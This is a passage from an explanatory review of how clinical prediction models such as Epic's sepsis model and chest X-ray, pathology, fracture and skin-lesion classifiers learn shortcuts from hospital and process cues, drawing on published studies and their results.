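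These results make it unlikely that ESM v2 depends on antibiotic, culture or lactate orders as heavily as its predecessor may have done. They can't rule out reliance on earlier signs of clinicians' concern, such as a prompt blood count or a nursing assessment. Cutting off the scores removes orders from the inputs, but the label still depends on them. A high AUROC therefore shows that the model can pick out patients whom doctors will later culture and treat, but it is little evidence of how well the model detects sepsis that doctors never recognise.

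### Why repeated alerts look less accurate

Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction, a gap explained in the opening section. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 per prediction, although both teams worked in the Boston area, ran ESM v2 silently and looked eight hours ahead. One difference is that Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's general version without local training.

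The way each study calculated AUROC may matter more. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so they only compared patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time. Dutta and colleagues appear to have pooled all predictions. Sepsis usually begins early in the stay, and high scores are also more common then. In the Tuttle study, 13.6% of predictions reached the alert threshold in the first two hours, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. A model based only on time since arrival would therefore do better than chance in a pooled analysis but score 0.5 in an hour-by-hour one.

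Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the average AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can mute a later, better-timed alert. Wong and colleagues found that muting reduced the number of alerts but left their accuracy low. At the thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, counted per encounter, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 high scores to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

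### What produced the improvement

Epic changed the type of model, the label, the inputs and the use of local data. Making or omitting each change separately would give 16 possible versions. Published evaluations cover three of them (ESM v1, ESM v2 with local training and ESM v2 without it), but none reports results for all three on the same patients.

The new label at least explains why Epic's results now agree with those of independent teams. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for ESM v2 at three sites, according to Wong and colleagues, and independent teams using Sepsis-3 found similar or higher values. For ESM v1, Epic and the Michigan team had dated sepsis onset differently. However, agreement on a label does not prove that a model warns earlier.

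Some of the improvement also extends to sepsis definitions the model was not trained on. Dutta and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.94 for SEP-1 and 0.85 for the CDC's definition. ESM v2 has therefore learned more than the rules of Sepsis-3, although the many emergency visits also raise these AUROCs.

The model's reduced reliance on antibiotics is a plausible cause, and it fits the small drop before clinicians' first orders. A better model of physiology would also fit, since trees can capture combinations of measurements that a logistic regression misses unless someone specifies them. To separate the two explanations, Epic or a hospital would have to retrain ESM v2 with and without medications, procedures and information about missing tests, then compare the versions on the same patients.

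### Local retraining as a remedy

Dutta and colleagues trained ESM v2 locally on about 250,000 past encounters, matching each input to its equivalent in their own records. Epic set the inputs and the model's structure. Patrick Lyons, who led the nine-hospital study of ESM v1 and later co-wrote the four-system evaluation of ESM v2, told STAT (2022) that Epic's changes would probably improve accuracy at many hospitals, even those with very different patients.

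Retraining should stop a model from relying on lactate orders at the invented hospital D, where everyone is tested on arrival and the order therefore carries no information. At hospital C, where doctors order the test only when they suspect sepsis, a retrained model would still rely on the order. Local training can therefore adapt a model to a hospital's practices without making it less dependent on them, and the model may need retraining whenever those practices change.

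*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* warns of feedback loops in which alerts prompt treatment for patients who never develop sepsis. If a model already in use is retrained with a Sepsis-3 label, any of those patients who also had organ dysfunction from another cause could be counted as sepsis cases. The retrained model would then learn from its false alarms as if they were correct.

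There is little evidence that local training improves accuracy. Wong and colleagues say they can't judge the untuned model because all four of their sites had tuned it. Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version and found an AUROC of 0.86 per patient, which is within the 0.82 to 0.92 range of the tuned versions. This suggests that much of ESM v2's accuracy doesn't depend on local training, although the patients and scoring rules differed between the studies. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* notes that most newly proposed risk models do worse on outside data and suggests local retraining as a possible remedy.

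Sepsis Watch, a neural network that Duke University's hospital has used since 2018, also performed well at hospitals in Ohio. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments there. Duke had trained the model on patients from 2014 and 2015, and the Ohio data came from 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.88 on held-out patients at Duke. At a sensitivity of 60%, the positive predictive value was 16% to 24%, close to ESM v2's 13% to 26%, although the two studies counted alerts differently.

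Sepsis Watch also uses medication administrations, so a model with process features among its inputs can transfer to new hospitals. This may be because emergency departments in North Carolina and Ohio treat suspected sepsis in similar ways. The test does not show whether the model warned of sepsis before doctors suspected it. The sepsis definition used as the model's label required a blood culture order, and Valan and colleagues compared the timing of warnings with when patients met that definition, not with clinicians' first actions. They also point out that local tuning, which their model did not use, takes expertise, staff and computing equipment.

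Many hospitals have not moved to ESM v2. According to Epic figures cited by Dutta and colleagues, 125 health care organisations were using ESM v1 and 78 were using ESM v2 in May 2025. Wong and colleagues report that by August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using ESM v2, while more than 100 organisations were still using ESM v1.

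## Chest X-ray classifiers tested at other hospitals

Both versions of the Epic model use named inputs, so an outsider can at least ask whether antibiotics are among them. A neural network that classifies X-rays has no such list, so researchers usually check whether it relies on hospital markers by testing it on images from another hospital.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems to test whether a pneumonia classifier kept its accuracy at outside hospitals. This is the journal version of the study that ranked X-rays by hospital alone. The researchers knew of no earlier work that had tested this for such networks. They rebuilt CheXNet, a published pneumonia classifier, for a simulated screening task. Their models were for research and were not in clinical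 use.

### Five comparisons across three hospital systems

The three collections differed in more than location:

| | NIH Clinical Center | Mount Sinai | Indiana University network |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| X-rays labelled as pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |
| Source of labels | Software reading the reports | Software trained on 405 hand-labelled reports | People reading the reports |

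Zech and colleagues trained one network on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They held back a fifth of the patients at each of these sites for internal tests and used the Indiana images only for external tests.

| Training images | Internal AUROC | New hospital | External AUROC | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | <0.001 |
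| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 | 0.58 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 | <0.001 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 | 0.27 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 | 0.001 |

The AUROC was lower at the new hospital in all five comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The other two, both at Indiana, don't show that the networks transferred well, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network's AUROC there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, which includes both a large fall and a small improvement.

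The jointly trained network had the biggest fall in AUROC, from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but the 0.931 was misleading. Like the 0.861 from ranking by hospital alone, it came largely from pairs of patients at different hospitals. The fall does not mean the network got worse at reading lungs in Indiana. Its 0.815 there was higher than the AUROC of either single-hospital network in Indiana, and higher than its own AUROC within Mount Sinai (0.805) or within NIH (0.733).

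The inflated figure would matter to a hospital planning to use the network for screening. Zech and colleagues set the threshold in each test so that the network caught 95% of pneumonia cases. It then correctly cleared 71% of patients without pneumonia on the pooled images, but 45% on the Mount Sinai images alone, 23% on the NIH images alone, and 23% on the Indiana images.

Adding external data to a test set can inflate a score in the same way. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.802 there, 0.717 at NIH and 0.756 in Indiana. When the researchers pooled the test images from all three, its AUROC rose to 0.871, even though it had done worse at the two added hospitals.

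### What identifies a hospital in an X-ray

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

One clue to an image's hospital was the small metal letter that radiology technicians place on or beside the patient to mark left or right, because its style and position vary between hospitals. Covering the letters would not have hidden the hospital. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that differences in how staff take the images and how software processes and compresses them also reveal the hospital.

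The 36 regions are not fully independent. In a post about the work, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech explains that the network blends neighbouring parts of the image, so a single marker can affect a wider area than it covers. The same marker may therefore have caused the network's certainty in more than one region.

Departments within a hospital were just as easy to distinguish. A network separated 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai into those taken on inpatient wards and those taken in the emergency department without an error. The researchers found the reason only by looking through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with distinctive text and inverted colours, so that air looked white. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against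 32.8%). A model trained and used at a single hospital can therefore still rely on markers of where an X-ray was taken.

A portable scanner is a process feature as well as a site marker, since staff bring it to the bedside when a patient is too ill to go to the radiology department. The network gave one image in Zech's post a 5% risk of pneumonia, higher than for about 97% of the images in that collection. A map of how each part of the image affected this score showed that the edges of the frame contributed most and that the suspicious area of the lung lowered it. Such maps are inexact, but the example fits the researchers' concern. Doctors everywhere use portable scanners for very sick patients, so this feature would probably help a network at other hospitals too. Zech points out that it would still not be a sign of pneumonia, and that the doctor who ordered the bedside X-ray would already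 know about it.

### Moving the pneumonia cases between hospitals

A network that can identify the hospital may not use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every group, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the percentage at each hospital varied from group to group.

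| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUROC | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on internal tests. When the label was equally common at the training hospitals, the AUROC in Indiana was nearly the same as on internal tests, even though Indiana had different scanners, patients and labelling. This is much stronger evidence for a shortcut than the five original comparisons, because the researchers varied the suspected cause and the gap between internal and Indiana performance appeared and disappeared with it.

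The evidence that the unequal rates made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker. All four had a lower AUROC there than the balanced network, but the confidence intervals were wide (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one). The paper also compares each network's internal and external results, not the networks with each other in Indiana. Changing how many cases came from each hospital also changed the kind of pneumonia the networks learned from. In the first group, 99% of the cases came from Mount Sinai, where most X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients.

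### COVID-19 classifiers and their separate image sources

In Zech's pooled data, the hospital predicted the diagnosis strongly but imperfectly. Many developers of COVID-19 classifiers used data in which the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that researchers built thousands of models in 2020 to find COVID-19 on X-rays and CT scans.

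DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated the most popular way of assembling data for COVID-19 classifiers. The positive images were 408 X-rays from an online collection that its curators gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. The negative images were the same 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues used, all taken by 2015, years before COVID-19 existed. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as in markers, cropping or how patients stood, therefore matched the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding.

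They trained networks on these images and tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The networks did well on held-out images from the original sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the original images than on other Spanish ones.

That second result surprised the researchers, who had expected fewer shortcuts in images from a single region. But the Spanish positives and negatives also came from separate collections, the negatives from one hospital and the positives from several, in different years. An image's source therefore still matched its label, even though the sources were more alike.

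DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the fall. Simpler models, which might have been less able to learn complicated shortcuts, showed the same gap. The label might also have meant something different in Spain. Published X-rays tend to show visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient with a positive test can have a normal X-ray. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. This makes a difference in labelling an unlikely explanation, but doesn't fully exclude a difference in severity, since published X-rays may show more striking disease than is typical of X-rays on which a radiologist notes signs.

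The researchers used saliency maps, which estimate which parts of an image influenced the output, to find the shortcuts. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm, none of which radiologists normally use to assess COVID-19. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. It often added or removed markers and changed the borders. It also made the lungs more or less opaque, which showed that networks could learn real signs of the disease from the same data.

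DeGrave and colleagues edited images by hand. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also moved the shoulders in another negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in positive images, and the predicted odds rose by a factor of about 700. In each case, at most four of 1,000 random changes of the same size had as large an effect. Because these results come from individual images, they don't show how often a marker determined the prediction.

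The researchers conclude that less than half of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the rest may have come from shortcuts that work at both the original and new hospitals. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex at either, which would help wherever more men than women had the disease. The argument is reasonable, but the researchers did not measure how much of the remaining performance depended on such features.

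According to Physics World, research groups had generally published instructions for building their models rather than the trained models, so the Washington team reconstructed the models and audited hundreds of versions. When the journal version came out, DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent". Several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the original models, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

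Better data collection can prevent at least some of these shortcuts. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later searched four COVID-19 collections with networks designed to detect specific image differences. It found that sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The networks could not detect other kinds of shortcut.

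### Cancer slides that identify the hospital

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of stained tissue, and the colours depend on the laboratory's dyes and how long it applies them. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection to which many hospitals contributed. A network identified the submitting hospital with an average AUROC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. A model given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between patients can't explain most of the network's performance. Software that standardises the slides' colours reduced the network's AUROC only modestly, and the average stayed above 0.85 for every cancer.

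Howard and colleagues then measured how much testing on the same hospitals used in training had inflated the results of other predictions. They divided the slides into three parts, trained the network on two and tested it on the third. In one version, slides from the same hospital could appear in both the training and test data. In the other, all of a hospital's slides stayed in the same part, so the test slides always came from hospitals that were not used in training.

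| What the network predicted | AUROC, hospitals shared | AUROC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *ALK* gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Across 58 such predictions, the AUROC fell by an average of 0.069. Of the 56 that had worked when the training and test data shared hospitals, 20 stopped working when the researchers kept the hospitals separate. Predictions with a well-known visible basis, such as tumour grade or whether a breast cancer had oestrogen receptors, changed little. This pattern is consistent with networks relying on hospital markers mainly when the tissue has few visible features that help the prediction.

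Some of the losses may have other causes. Results for the rare mutations could have shifted by chance, and keeping hospitals apart can hide a real biological pattern that occurs at only one of them. The researchers found more direct evidence in slides from the University of Chicago, the only contributor where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with Chicago's slides were more likely than networks trained without them to misclassify its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry.

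A network can learn hospital markers even when its developers train it only to recognise cancer. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks with the same structure on atlas slides from more than 140 institutions. One had been trained on everyday photographs, and its internal features predicted a slide's institution with 70% accuracy. The other had been trained to classify cancer types on slides from the same atlas, and its features predicted the institution with over 86% accuracy.

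The problem has persisted in foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad collections of images and then adapt to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and found that all strongly encoded the medical centre a slide came from. When classifiers built on these models misidentified a cancer type, they tended to confuse it with other cancers from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later analysis of 20 models in which none was fully robust, though models with more training data tended to do better. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) attempts a fix by retraining ten models and measures the results on slides from 34 centres.

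### Multi-hospital tests in 2025 and 2026

Testing at outside hospitals is still far from routine. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted a foundation model to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in only 173 (24.5%).

One large test found that chest X-ray models performed nearly as well on images from other hospitals. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 153,255 X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on images from NIH and Stanford. The networks predicted seven labels, including pneumonia and a normal X-ray. At the resolution the researchers recommend, the average AUROC was 0.009 to 0.015 lower at NIH than in the internal test, and 0.023 to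 0.027 lower at Stanford. The best network reached 0.783 at NIH and 0.807 at Stanford.

Some of these networks were built on foundation models, while others had first been trained on labelled everyday photographs, as CheXNet had. Both kinds performed almost as well at other hospitals, so the use of foundation models can't explain the good transfer. Training at a single hospital system may have helped, because the networks couldn't learn differences between systems as shortcuts. Similar labels don't seem to explain the transfer, since the same software had labelled the Boston and Stanford images, yet performance fell more at Stanford than at NIH.

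*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found bigger losses when it trained several types of network on public X-ray collections and tested each network on the collections it had not been trained on. Performance on those other collections was consistently poor and depended more on the pair of collections than on the type of network. Measures that depend on disease prevalence or the decision threshold fell much more than the AUROC. A model can therefore rank patients at a new hospital almost as well as before and still raise too many alerts at its old threshold.

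*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) found that a network for detecting tuberculosis was almost perfect on held-out images from its own source but much less accurate on two outside collections. It also found a problem specific to foundation models: their developers may have already used the images in a supposedly external test. CheXficient's developers, for example, had already used the Vietnamese collection that would have served as its test. For other models, outsiders cannot tell because the developers have not documented which images they used.

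Commercial products can also perform unevenly. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR, a product with the European CE mark, at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Radiologists used CT scans of all 940 patients to check what the X-rays should have shown. Overall, the product caught 19 of 21 collapsed lungs and 29 of 32 fractures, with a specificity of 98% for both.

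Sensitivity for consolidation, the clouding of the lung that pneumonia often causes, ranged from 43% to 86% across hospitals. The differences could have been due to chance because one hospital had only 14 cases. Specificity ranged from 73% to 92%, which chance is unlikely to explain. The positive predictive value ranged from 7% to 72%, partly because consolidation was about six times as common at one hospital as at another. Basar and colleagues list possible causes, including differences in patients, scanners and image processing, but say that their study can't determine which mattered.

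Another system did well on most findings in an external test of 1,092 X-rays, with AUROCs ranging from 0.81 for partial lung collapse to 0.96 for pneumothorax. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a trial of the system, reports these results but acknowledges a gap between internal and external results and calls for more testing before hospitals adopt the system.

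One response to such gaps is to retrain the classifier on local images. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports that earlier work in Thailand by the same developers closed much of the gap this way. As with the sepsis models, some of that improvement could come from the classifier learning local shortcuts.

### Why a fall in accuracy has several explanations

An internal test and an external test use different patients, and some patients are harder to classify than others. Comparing two networks on the same images removes that difference. The results Zech and colleagues published allow this comparison for NIH and Mount Sinai:

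| Test images | Network trained at that hospital | Network from the other hospital | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.033 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.695 | 0.107 |

The Mount Sinai network transferred better than the NIH network when each was compared with the locally trained network on the same images. Its AUC fell more between hospitals, by 0.085 at NIH compared with 0.055 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai. But it came close to matching the local network at NIH, so much of its apparent loss probably reflects images that were harder for both networks. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues appear to have used a similar comparison with locally trained networks, which makes their small gaps more convincing.

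Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts. The Mount Sinai network was trained on more than ten times as many pneumonia images as the NIH network, which may be why it performed better at other hospitals. A network trained at the test hospital also benefits from learning that hospital's labelling habits. At Mount Sinai, the software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. A network trained under a stricter standard would lose accuracy there even if it based its predictions only on the lungs.

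A model's measured performance can change with the mix of patients, even within one hospital. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used what was known before each X-ray to estimate the patient's prior probability of having a finding. Models tended to have a lower AUROC among patients with a high prior probability. Their performance also fell when the researchers balanced the data so that the earlier information no longer predicted the finding. As with ESM v2, a model could therefore have a lower AUROC at a hospital that sees fewer low-risk patients.

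Milder illness can lower a classifier's AUROC, just as losing a shortcut can. All the Indiana patients were outpatients, so a network that had learned to associate portable scanners with pneumonia would have lost that clue there. But outpatients also tend to be less ill, and mild pneumonia is harder to see on an X-ray. A lower AUROC in Indiana is therefore not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

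## Experiments that remove, balance or plant a suspected shortcut

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing only the suspected cue. Hiding every sign of a portable scanner would change a network's scores if the network relied on those signs, but not if the pneumonia in Indiana was simply harder to see.

A drop in accuracy can't show whether a network uses a cue, because a network can contain a cue without using it. A typical image network converts each X-ray into a long list of numbers, and its last layer multiplies those numbers by weights and adds them up to get a score. The network contains a cue, such as the scanner model, if a separate classifier can work out the cue from the list, and it uses the cue if changing the cue alone changes the score. If the last layer gives no weight to the numbers that reveal the scanner model, the network contains that cue but doesn't use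 it.

Finding a cue in a network's features is weak evidence that the network uses it to make predictions. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) fed hip X-rays to a network trained only on everyday photographs. From the features it computed, simple classifiers identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00 and the scanner's brand with 0.98. The network therefore encoded information about the scanner before it had been trained to detect fractures. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* also separates what a network encodes from how it performs. It measures how strongly a network encodes a patient attribute, then checks whether that strength is correlated with unequal performance between groups of patients.

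### Hip fractures in matched patients

Badgeley and colleagues then tested whether a fracture classifier built on this network used such cues. They had 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai in New York, and about 3% of the images showed a fracture. They also had five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 process variables, including the department, the scanner and the priority of the order.

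The classifier's AUROC for fractures was 0.78. A model that used only the process variables reached 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

The researchers used the same 207 fracture images in every test but changed the fracture-free images they compared them with. In the first test, they picked the fracture-free images at random. In the others, they matched each fracture image with the fracture-free image whose recorded variables were most similar. The table combines the published AUROCs with counts from Badgeley and colleagues' 2018 preprint.

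| How the fracture-free images were chosen | AUROC | Fractures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 |
| Matched on patient and process variables | 0.52 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 |

The classifier detected about three quarters of the fractures in every test, but its false alarm rate rose from 23% to 63% when the fracture-free patients resembled the fracture patients in symptoms, scanner and department. The 95% confidence interval for the last AUROC was 0.46 to 0.58, so any remaining ability to detect fractures was small.

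Matching on age and sex alone barely changed the AUROC. A researcher who matched only on age and sex would have wrongly concluded that the classifier based its predictions on the appearance of the bones.

The experiment shows less clearly which cues the classifier used. Age and a recent fall raise the risk of a fracture at any hospital, so some of the lost accuracy came from features that are not shortcuts. Matching on symptoms also happened to equalise the fracture rate on the two most common scanners, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may partly reflect the scanner. Adding the image to a model with both patient and process variables raised its AUROC from 0.87 to 0.91, which suggests that the image added information beyond those variables and is hard to reconcile with the 0.52.

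The classifier was also weak. To save time, because they had many models to compare, the researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, trained on only 572 fracture images, and condensed the network's output to ten numbers per image. A fine crack might not survive this processing, and a classifier that can't detect cracks can learn only from the other cues.

Badgeley and colleagues also ran the matching test on a stronger network, which Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. Its AUROC was 0.99 on both random and matched images. This network was trained on twice as many images, a higher share of which showed fractures, and its input was an enlarged crop of the hip joint. The Adelaide data offered fewer variables to match on, which made the test easier to pass. The result still shows that a network that detects the fracture itself can keep its score after matching.

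The Mount Sinai team also simulated how the network's reliance on these cues could mislead a radiologist. A radiologist who knows that the patient fell may treat the network's score as separate evidence, although the score already reflects the fall. The team simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUROC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model that learned from both together but above the 0.79 of the patient variables alone.

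### Collapsed lungs with and without drains

Researchers can also split a test set by the suspected cue. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) did this for a version of CheXNet trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain. The drain is the treatment, so these are the patients who most need a diagnosis.

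The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the images with a pneumothorax. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

The positive predictive value was also higher with a drain (0.90) than without (0.60), but this comparison exaggerates the problem because cases with drains were four times as common as cases without. If both groups had the same number of false alarms and the network caught the same share of cases in each, the positive predictive value without drains would still be only about 0.69.

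Splitting the patients by whether they had a drain shows that the network did badly on the patients who matter most. It is weaker evidence that the drain was the reason, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, doctors may leave a small collapse undrained, and a small collapse is harder to see. A network can also do worse on a subgroup without any known shortcut. The Adelaide hip network passed the matching test, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that it missed 10% of subtle fractures, compared with 2% of fractures overall.

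Other experiments make the drain a more convincing explanation. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on both the NIH images and CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, when the test excluded images with drains. The AUROC of 0.23 that Kina and Petersen obtained by reversing the link between drains and disease is stronger evidence. Harder cases can lower an AUROC towards 0.5, but they can't explain why a network ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

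### Ink on skin lesions

The clearest way to show that a model uses a cue is to compare its predictions for the same patient before and after adding the cue. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes such an experiment with a melanoma classifier that was trained on more than 120,000 magnified images of skin and approved as a medical device in Europe.

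The researchers photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 benign moles), then drew on the skin with a violet surgical marker and photographed the same lesions again. They then cropped the images to remove the ink.

| Image | Melanomas caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

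The ink more than tripled the false alarms. The lesions were the same, so a different mix of patients or harder cases cannot explain the change. DeGrave and colleagues had swapped markers between individual X-rays, but in this experiment the researchers could measure how often the cue changed a decision.

The AUROC fell by only 0.047. That drop alone would have made the problem look minor, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, and raising every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

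Surgical ink is a process feature, since a doctor usually marks a lesion after deciding that it needs attention. A network that responds to the ink is relying on the doctor's suspicion, as a sepsis model does when it responds to a lactate order. The researchers suggest that markings were common in the melanoma images used for training, but they did not test this. The cropped row does not isolate the effect of ink, because the network did better on cropped images than on images of unmarked skin. Cropping must also have removed other distractions or given the network a closer view of the lesion. The study included only 23 melanomas, so it provides little evidence about sensitivity.

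### Training data skewed on purpose

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, planted the shortcut in the training data, whereas the experiments described above tested networks already trained on ordinary clinical images. The task was to recognise heart failure, and their main dataset covered 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. At least two clinicians reviewed each patient's chart and images to assign the label.

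The researchers first confirmed that networks could detect the cues they intended to plant. A network detected a patient's sex from the Michigan X-rays with an AUROC of 0.96, a pacemaker with 0.97, and obesity with 0.91.

They then selected training patients so that one attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. In the version skewed by sex, for instance, a patient's sex was enough to predict the label. The test patients had no such link. For comparison, the researchers trained a second network on a similar number of patients without the skew. They repeated the experiment with two public collections, using pneumonia as the diagnosis.

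| Collection | Diagnosis | AUROC, no skew | AUROC, skewed by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | Pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Because the researchers controlled the skew, this is good evidence that it caused the loss. The networks' errors are understandable, because when sex and diagnosis match perfectly, the training data doesn't indicate which one to learn. Still, most of the networks' AUROCs stayed above 0.5, so those networks learned something about the disease.

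Skews by age, body mass index, race, marital status and insurance also lowered performance. Only the pacemaker skew caused no loss when pacemakers matched the diagnosis, although the network could detect them almost perfectly. The network appears to have contained this cue without using it. However, only 9% of the Michigan patients had a pacemaker, and Jabbour and colleagues caution that the estimate is imprecise.

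They also measured more directly how much the network used the planted attribute, by checking how well its heart failure score predicted that attribute. In a test set where age and heart failure are unrelated, a score based only on the disease should not predict age. A score that predicts age well and heart failure badly is evidence that the network uses signs of age, wherever they appear in the image.

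### Diet from knee X-rays

All these experiments require researchers to suspect a particular cue. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) avoided that requirement by choosing a target that the images should not reveal. They trained networks to tell from knee X-rays whether patients ate refried beans or drank beer. They used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research collection, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

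Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that networks predicting diet from knee images had an AUROC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. No one thinks eating beans changes how a knee looks, so the networks must have used something else that was correlated with diet.

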